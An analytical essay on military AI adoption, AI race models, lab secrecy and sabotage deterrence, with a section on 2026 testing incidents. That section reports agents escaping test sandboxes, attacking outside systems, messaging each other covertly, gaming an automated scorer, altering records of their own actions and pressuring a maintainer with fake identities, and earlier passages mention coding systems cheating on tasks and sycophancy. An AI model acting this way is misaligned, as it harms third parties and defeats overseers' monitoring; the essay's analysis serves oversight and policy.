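In 1968 Carl Walske told weapon designers what chance of an accidental nuclear explosion the Pentagon would accept. Hegseth ordered his staff to measure how fast AI systems reach users, how much people use them and what they contribute to missions, but he set no limit on how often they may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West had already argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that engineers set strict safety thresholds during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, and that people now cite a supposed race with China as a reason to abandon those thresholds. They want military AI to meet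 the standards that apply to other safety-critical systems.

Those standards are hard to meet within a 30-day deadline, though how hard depends on the task. As with Sandia's switches, testers would need to check about 3,000 tasks without finding a serious mistake to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Checking 100 a day for a month is feasible for summarising documents. For a limit of one in a million, which Walske applied to warheads in accidents, they would need to check about 100,000 a day, and they would have to repeat the tests for the next model.

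The department also has few people to oversee its use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The finding comes from the Government Accountability Office, which also criticised NORAD's computers in 1981.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

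CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the US war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An intelligence report had circulated in the military that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after a closer look at the intelligence showed that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

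*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the cause. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like the product of ordinary analysis.

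NORAD's false attack messages of June 1980 also came in a trusted format, but officers could check them against the sensors. Readers of the ship report had no second source in front of them, and the analyst's second use of AI only changed how the finding looked, so it could not catch the mistake. A person caught it by going back to the original intelligence. That check came very late and may have depended on somebody's initiative, since CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying AI output.

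CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passage that shows which of them supported each detail. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. The Pentagon did not confirm the story, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. (The summary in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's own text credits officials.)

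The planned interception is therefore fairly well supported for an anonymous story, but the claim that it "almost started a war" comes from one source. A war would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and both governments to let the fighting spread. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapon ingredients to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. The case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without using a chatbot.

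AI may still make such mistakes more common because so many people use it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one query in 100 million produces a false report serious enough to set off an operation, and that each user makes one query a day. This would happen about once every three and a half years with 80,000 users, and about once every 67 days with 1.5 million.

Nobody has shown that Hegseth's strategy caused the incident. It happened within months of the memo, but none of the accounts identifies the chatbot or explains why the analyst relied on it. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, suspect a connection. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked for independent investigations of the ship episode and of a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly used outdated map data. They also criticised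 the department for treating governance as an obstacle to adopting AI.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, says in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also says that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, some parts of the military already had too few trained people to check AI's output when they adopted it, and slower adoption would help only if the Pentagon used the time to train more.

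Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that fear of rogue AI has distracted the public from this episode. The chatbot caused trouble without hostile goals, because people trusted an ordinary error and acted on it. His point about attention is fair, but rogue AI and misplaced trust in AI are both accident risks, and the same haste could increase both.

### Why racing might cause accidents

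Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, argued in his 2018 report *Technology Roulette* that pursuing technological superiority would increase the risk of losing control. Later writers have tried to explain more exactly how competition increases that risk.

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, contributed a chapter to the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Brundage argues that developers know how to make AI smarter but do not yet know how to understand or control it reliably. He says they cut corners on understanding and control because being first brings rewards.

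His evidence comes from the companies. Developers used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Better testing methods might explain some of the change but not all of it, because companies were not also fixing more of the known faults before release. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and coding systems from several companies sometimes cheated on the problems they were given. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also stated in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did.

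These examples show companies cutting corners under commercial pressure, but harms such as flattery are far from catastrophic. Brundage expected the stakes to rise as governments adopted the same systems for national security. He worried especially about a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. The two countries' forces would be tightly coupled, creating a danger much like that of Soviet officers answering an American alert with one of their own.

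Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to lose control of it. Instead, they start from the assumptions of people who want to race:

1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other country's military.
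2. A system that powerful could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control, so the same assumption makes losing control as bad as possible.
3. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved in a sudden leap, since otherwise rivals would catch up. A sudden leap leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.
4. The race itself then moves people and computing power from work on control to work on capability.

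They add that rivals with the same beliefs might attack or sabotage the project, and that if it succeeded, whoever controlled it could threaten democracy at home.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race for superintelligence because the winner takes everything. It applies less to Hegseth's strategy, which mainly aims to put existing commercial models to use. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead, which they do not oppose.

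They also admit that a government might race even if it agreed with most of this. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control of it. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Holding back becomes the better choice if the government thinks Chinese dominance would be less than half as bad as losing control, or if an agreement could bring the chance that China builds one below 10%.

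Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because both sides would prefer it. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a government that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two. As in Schelling's model of surprise attack, each side's choice depends heavily on how much it thinks it could gain by moving alone.

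### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *x*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

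A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

How careful the teams are depends on what they know. If they don't know anyone's skill, even their own, each chooses precautions of *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. If each team knows only its own skill, *x*, it chooses *x* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *e*), with the same maximum. If they all know everything, the leading team takes precautions equal to its lead divided by *e*. If it took more, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

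The table applies these formulas with *μ* = 4 and *e* = 1.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's skill | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, and so does more knowledge. Two teams that know nothing can both be careful because neither has reason to think the other is close behind. Once they know everything, a leader who is only 0.3 ahead takes 30% of the possible precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With two fully informed teams, cutting enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 23% to 12%.

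The finding about knowledge does not always hold. If cutting corners matters much more than skill, with *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the risk for two teams is 50% when they know neither team's skill, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when they know both. Learning about the rival then reduces the risk, though knowing neither team's skill is still safest. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) studies races in which a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. When states can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically to win. This openness usually lowers the risk compared with each state knowing only its own capability, except when small leads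 decide the race.

Trager notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. During the Second World War, many scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that Germany was ahead, when its programme was far behind. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, when the United States was. In both cases, the side that was ahead hurried because it could not see how weak its rival was, though neither case shows that secrecy is dangerous in itself.

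*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) explains why better safety research can reduce the danger of a race less than expected. It examines when states will use a risky technology before learning how to limit its dangers. The lagging state waits until it has caught up if the states are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. A capable and highly hostile lagging state may use the technology sooner. Safety gains can then encourage states to deploy it earlier, which offsets some of the benefit.

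A hypothetical government will deploy a system only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. The risk is now 12%, so the government plans to wait a year, by which time engineers will have cut the risk to 2%. If a research breakthrough cuts today's risk to 9%, the government will deploy at once, so the breakthrough will have raised the risk it takes from 2% to 9%. This could not happen if the government were committed to waiting the full year whatever the researchers found. The research still helps governments that would have deployed immediately without it.

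### The case for speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes the opposite side from Brundage in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but not how far their rivals have got or what they intend, and so assume the worst. She points out that the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, while they were deeply uncertain about each other. In her view, a faster and more open race could shorten the period before AGI, and AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

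The missile gap supports part of her argument, since American fears shrank once satellites had photographed the Soviet launch sites. But the satellites reduced the uncertainty without anyone having to build missiles faster. Kreps acknowledges that speed alone would not be enough, and she assumes that governments could observe things like test results and the scale of training. She also accepts that a state that revealed its progress might lose out to one that kept quiet. The collection's editors identify this as the main difficulty, because the pressure to hurry may also make governments less open.

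Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, speeding up would shorten the ambiguous period only a little.

Suppose that this period carries a 2% risk of war each year and that a careful arrival of AGI carries a 5% risk of a catastrophic accident. Cutting the wait from 20 years to 10 by hurrying then lowers the total danger as long as the accident risk stays below about 22%. If hurrying cuts the wait from four years to two, the accident risk must stay below about 9%. These figures are invented, but they show why her argument fits her own timetable better than it fits his. Progress since 2025 looks closer to his timetable.

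Kreps also considered whether a model's false statement could lead to escalation if people trusted it and based further decisions on it. She thought such errors were becoming rare and wanted armed forces to test systems early so that they could agree on how to handle failures. The ship episode was an error of this kind. It supports her call for testing, but it also shows that a military can use AI long before deciding how to check it.

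More often, officials who favour speed argue simply that a less careful rival might win. They told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind in case it had to fight China. The Decoder describes Georgetown University research on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, which show China testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence and finding targets. If both sides are going to use AI in war, a country that waits for certainty may lose a battle it could have won, and its caution would not stop its enemy's systems from causing an accident.

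This is a good reason to adopt useful military tools quickly, but not to skip checks that take little time, because a false report can also weaken a country. The aircraft and troops that went after the Chinese ship were not available for the war with Iran.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,300 AI workers were calling for slower development. Critics, including some inside the Trump administration, asked, "What about China?" They believed the United States was about six months ahead and feared losing that lead.

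In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and in November he gave details in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

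Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue.

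Three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead, so if the estimate is right, this delay barely helps China catch up. It also gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare. Its main value would be the work Anthropic's engineers do before training begins, when they can still change the design.

Rules for every American company would slow progress more, which would make the objection about China more serious. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length while China lost no time, two or three waits would use up the six-month lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because companies could continue other research during a wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would also get them later.

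Sacks's suspicion is reasonable too, because a large company can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a small one. But Amodei's rules would also delay Anthropic's products, and Congress could reduce the disadvantage to small companies by applying the rules only to the most powerful models.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead makes a disaster less likely only because the leader can use it to take precautions. People who want to protect the lead above all else overlook this part of its value. A country that is six months ahead may be safer from its rival, but the lead makes its own AI less likely to fail only if the country is willing to use some of that time for testing and repairs.

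## Does secrecy protect advanced AI or hide its flaws?

A developer that is six months ahead can spend some of that time testing its model, but a thief who copied the model could end the lead in a day. Secrecy protects that time, but it can also hide mistakes, as it did with the old switches in American hydrogen bombs. Whether it does more good than harm depends mostly on what the developer is hiding.

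### Four things a developer can hide

A developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training methods secret. It can also hide how capable the model is, for example at breaking into computers, and any safety failures, cases where the model did something harmful that nobody had asked for.

| What is secret | Who gains from the secrecy | Who loses the chance to find errors |
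|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone a thief might harm with the model | Researchers who study how a model works inside |
| Training methods | The developer and its country, which keep their lead | Outside specialists who might see that a method rewards cheating |
| Capability levels | A developer that fears regulators, competitors or a public backlash | Scientists who could check the company's tests |
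| Safety failures | The developer's managers, and briefly the owners of systems that are still open to attack | Other developers whose models may have the same fault |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, because a thief can use them at once and nobody can take them back. It is hardest to justify for safety failures, since a rival cannot build anything from the news that a model cheated on a test. However, a detailed account of a break-in could help criminals until engineers have fixed the vulnerabilities.

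It is harder to judge whether AI capability levels should be kept secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets of the Second World War, because governments hesitated to spend a fortune on something that might never work. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme in 1942, when its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima. An AI company that announces a breakthrough may likewise encourage its competitors to spend more.

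### The case for locking down the labs

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Lock Down the Labs* in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He complained that the leading American companies expected to build the most powerful weapon in the country's history but guarded their work about as well as an ordinary start-up. Thousands of employees could see the most important research secrets. Google DeepMind admitted that its protection of model weights was at the lowest level of its own scale.

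Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security partly for safety reasons. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. If China stole a model that could automate AI research, he expected the US and China to race ahead and skip precautions.

Theft also raises the risk of an accident, because it gives the model to another developer, who may be careless. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original developer has a 5% chance of losing control of the model and that a thief who skips the precautions has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them loses control is 24%. If the theft frightens the original developer into hurrying, and its risk doubles to 10%, the combined chance rises to 28%. Even a government that cared only about accidents would therefore have a reason to protect the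 model's weights. The thief might have built a similar model later anyway, but by then engineers might know more about controlling it.

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, which Aschenbrenner recommended as the best public guide, describes five levels of security. Only the fifth would give a company a realistic chance of protecting its weights from the most capable governments. It would probably require data centres with no internet connection, intensive vetting of staff, and approval by several people before any code runs. In a talk called *Security*, a leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force said that about 40 people from across the industry were working to give American companies the option of reaching that level within three years.

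Such measures slow people down. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would do better to advance at 90% of full speed with its secrets intact than at full speed while China copied everything. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later essay that also rates the companies' security as poor, warns that defences strong enough to stop a government would greatly slow safety research too. If they slowed it by a third, a 12-month lead would yield only eight months' worth of work, which is a real loss but still far better than the month or two that Aschenbrenner feared.

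He also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. By 2026, critics of an AI slowdown estimated the American lead at about six months, much less than the years he had hoped for. The short lead fits his prediction but doesn't confirm it, because Chinese developers can also catch up through their own research or by training their models on the answers of American ones.

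### What secrecy bought the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. Early in 1941 a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and vulnerable to Allied sabotage, and it never produced a bomb.

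Fermi's figures might have corrected the German mistake, but Ord points out that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

Secrecy was much less effective against the Soviet Union. Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British programmes leaked between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. British scientists finished a report on the feasibility of a bomb in July 1941, and Moscow had a summary by September. In March 1943, Moscow learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after American chemists first isolated plutonium. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme estimated that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Estimates of the time spying saved the Soviets usually range from one to two years.

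The secrecy itself revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals. After the war they compared two editions of an official American report and found that the censors had cut one sentence from the second, which alerted them to an important problem with reactors.

Ord wanted AI safety research to proceed alongside work on making AI more powerful. Some people had suggested working out how to control AI only just before it reached general intelligence. Ord reasoned that if ideas leak within two years even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos, rivals will be too close behind to leave time for that.

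But his range covers very different situations. A company that needed a year of safety work after a breakthrough would fall ten months short if the secret lasted two months, but could finish comfortably if it lasted two years. Ord acknowledges that the Soviet Union also had an unusually good spy network and many sympathisers in the West. Knowing the ideas did not give it uranium or factories, so it did not test a bomb until 1949, whereas a thief who copies model weights gets the finished product.

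Secrecy also led to worse decisions at home. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, won arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Szilard and Vannevar Bush, a senior wartime science official, had expected it much sooner, but the project's rules on sharing information had stifled their objections.

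Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one after four. He was confident partly because the United States was secretly trying to corner the world's uranium. This was the weakest part of his reasoning, since low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long. But he treated the effort as a state secret, so few people knew enough to question the assumption.

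President Truman believed him, and officials who expected a long American monopoly had less reason to compromise over international control of atomic energy. The talks might have failed anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, finds other explanations for the failure, including Cold War tensions and a Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance.

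The secrecy hurt the armed services too. In January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

### Who checks a secret project?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, expects secrecy to do similar harm in AI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He predicted that the first company to build AGI would hide it for longer while using it to build even more powerful systems, because the company would fear a public backlash, competitors and government interference.

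Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether those systems were safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Aschenbrenner gave a similar number when he argued that only dozens of people needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. If companies protect a method from spies by telling so few people, they also leave very few to check it.

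The number of reviewers can greatly affect the chance of finding a flaw. In an invented example where each qualified reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 40 independent reviewers would have a 33% chance of finding it, and 400 would have a 98% chance. Forty insiders would probably do worse than 33%, because people who share an employer, tools and assumptions tend to miss the same things. But extra reviewers cannot find a flaw that no existing method can detect. If half of all flaws were undetectable, 400 reviewers would find only about 49% of all flaws.

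Kokotajlo once thought openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would learn what was happening whatever the American public was told. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This argument is more convincing about China than about other American companies, which have no spy agencies. Public test scores would show those companies how far behind they were, and in some models of AI races, such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

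Under his proposals, companies would keep their weights closed but publish their best internal test results and explain why they thought their systems were safe. Employees could criticise that explanation in public without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the companies were using internally.

Guarding that many accounts would be difficult. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to about 40 large technology companies because it feared that hackers would misuse it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access through a system meant for Anthropic's outside contractors. Being able to use a model gives people much less than having its weights, but if the model is good at hacking, a large part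 of the danger comes from people using it.

### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, some OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment where the company was testing how well they could attack computers. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July, and it disclosed this the next day. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

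Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records, a review it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

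On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations without permission. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. According to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), the institute then reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits.

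OpenAI had little choice about going public once Hugging Face had reported the attack and OpenAI knew who was responsible. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, since its victims did not know about the break-ins. But Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had spoken up, and it found failures that everyone had missed for up to three months. OpenAI did not have to reveal any weights or training methods to prompt that search.

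The incidents also support one of Aschenbrenner's arguments for tighter security, that data centres with no internet connection would help contain a misaligned model as well as keep out spies. The models at OpenAI and Anthropic did their damage over connections that their developers believed they had blocked.

### What outsiders learned

AI executives soon pressed OpenAI for more detail (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), and the company promised a technical report. It published the 37-page report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked them to write.

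Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarises both reports. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another. METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The two accounts explain the agents' behaviour differently. OpenAI named the search for answers online as a primary cause. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers when they attacked Hugging Face, and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also worked hard to alter records of their own actions. The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also describes attempts to fool the scorer, but the outside reviewers gave concealment much more weight. Engineers who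 design monitoring systems need to know about the concealment, because a monitor that relies on an agent's records will fail if the agent can change them.

OpenAI also disclosed that one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

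METR and Redwood could not investigate that missed warning, because OpenAI had asked them to study only 7 to 13 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Without OpenAI's instructions, outsiders cannot judge whether the same was true of its agents. METR still called its access an "excellent precedent", because it included about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

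Anthropic and AISI described their incidents differently. Anthropic thought its own were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. One of those models, Mythos 5, was also the one that attempted to insert malicious code in the British test. In October AISI published a study of why it had done so, with "alignment failures" in the title. Both descriptions may be right, because the tests were different.

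AISI examined its own mistakes as well as the models'. It changed its testing rules and described "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Disclosures continued into September, and Biddle links to a report of a fourth incident at Anthropic.

### The American testing framework

The US government has been much less open about its own testing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing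 to release information about the framework.

Officials have good reasons to hide some details. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a list of a model's most dangerous abilities might interest criminals. But officials could publish what they test for, what result counts as a failure and who decides, without revealing the questions or the list. The Drell panel similarly published the Pentagon's numerical safety limits without revealing how to detonate a warhead.

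If officials never publish these rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules require tests for loss of control or only for ways an enemy might use the model. Groves kept his assumption about uranium secret, so nobody outside his circle could point out that it was wrong. The testing framework could contain a similar mistake.

### Can trusted reviewers replace openness?

Cleared reviewers, outside auditors and protected reporting channels can help find flaws while the model weights stay secure. They do less to get those flaws fixed, and other developers learn nothing from them unless someone publishes the findings.

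The nuclear record suggests that giving reviewers security clearances is not enough to get flaws fixed promptly. Hundreds of people with clearances saw the burned circuit boards at Sandia, yet the government took about a decade to begin the repairs. Cleared AI reviewers could easily face similar delays if they reported only to the developer, or only to officials who wanted the model quickly. The Drell panel had the advantage of reporting to Congress and publishing most of its conclusions.

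METR and Redwood showed that auditors can learn a lot from transcripts and interviews without the model's weights. Transcripts are sensitive too, since a rival could use a model's raw reasoning to train an imitation. But a company can share them with a few dozen reviewers under contract. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more than transcripts, and a company could let them work on its own machines.

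The larger weakness is that the company under investigation chose which week the auditors would study. A regulator or an independent board could set the scope instead. In late July, Anthropic was discussing a broader review with METR that would cover all the transcripts and include some access to the models.

Outside testing also brings its own risks. Anthropic's incidents began in the systems of an outside testing company, and AISI is also an outside tester. Both ran powerful models without the usual safeguards because they wanted to measure what the models could do. If each site had a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year, ten independent sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one. Test sites therefore need protection as strong as the developer's own, which makes outside testing slower and more expensive.

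A protected reporting channel lets employees take a warning past their managers without losing their jobs. It would have suited Sandia's engineers, who understood the danger. OpenAI's published account of its trouble in May suggests that the warning did not reach people who grasped its importance, not that anyone suppressed it. A reporting channel would probably have been little use there, because people use one only when they realise they have seen something serious.

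OpenAI's new procedure is a better answer to that problem. Automatic alerts now go to researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the Drell panel recommended for nuclear weapons. The half-hour limit is far less dangerous than the one presidents faced under launch on warning, since stopping a test by mistake wastes only time and computing power.

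Public registers can spread a warning from one company to the rest. The OECD has one, and its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is dated the day Anthropic announced the breaches. Sandia's Carl Carlson had wanted a similar channel for reports of nuclear accidents. But the OECD's register depends on what companies and journalists make public, so it would have had no entry for these breaches if Anthropic had said nothing.

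## Could threats to sabotage a rival's AI project create a new false-alarm danger?

A government that knows little about a rival's most advanced AI must guess how close the rival is to superintelligence. If it guesses "very close", it may be tempted to stop the project by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that this temptation could help keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power would warn the others that it will disable any project that seems likely to give one country sole control of superintelligence.

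### How the threat is meant to work

Each side would watch the other's chips, computing power, data centres and leading AI scientists. The proposal does not define exactly what would trigger sabotage, but its clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks has said that a recursion would probably take months and that a rival could detect and disrupt it.

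A government that saw a threatening AI project in a rival country would respond in stages. It might begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early stages would give the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expected deterrence by sabotage to be stable because AI projects are easy to damage. Advanced models need huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and most companies guard their work poorly. A government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. The threat is also meant to prevent accidents, since using AI systems to build better ones might produce a system that nobody controls, which would endanger every country.

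Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, draw an important distinction between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to act first, while the rival is still building. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the Cold War's logic, because peace then rested on second-strike forces, while MAIM would keep each side permanently ready to strike first.

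### Is it safer than launch on warning?

Both policies ask leaders to act on a warning before the feared harm arrives.

| | Launch on warning | Sabotaging an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the warning | Sensors report a definite event, a missile launch | Analysts infer progress from indirect signs |
| Time to decide | A few minutes | Probably weeks or months, possibly days |
| Cost of waiting | Losing the missiles in silos, but not the submarines | Disputed, from very little to permanent domination |
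| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after launch | Possible after mild sabotage, but not after deaths or a counter-attack |

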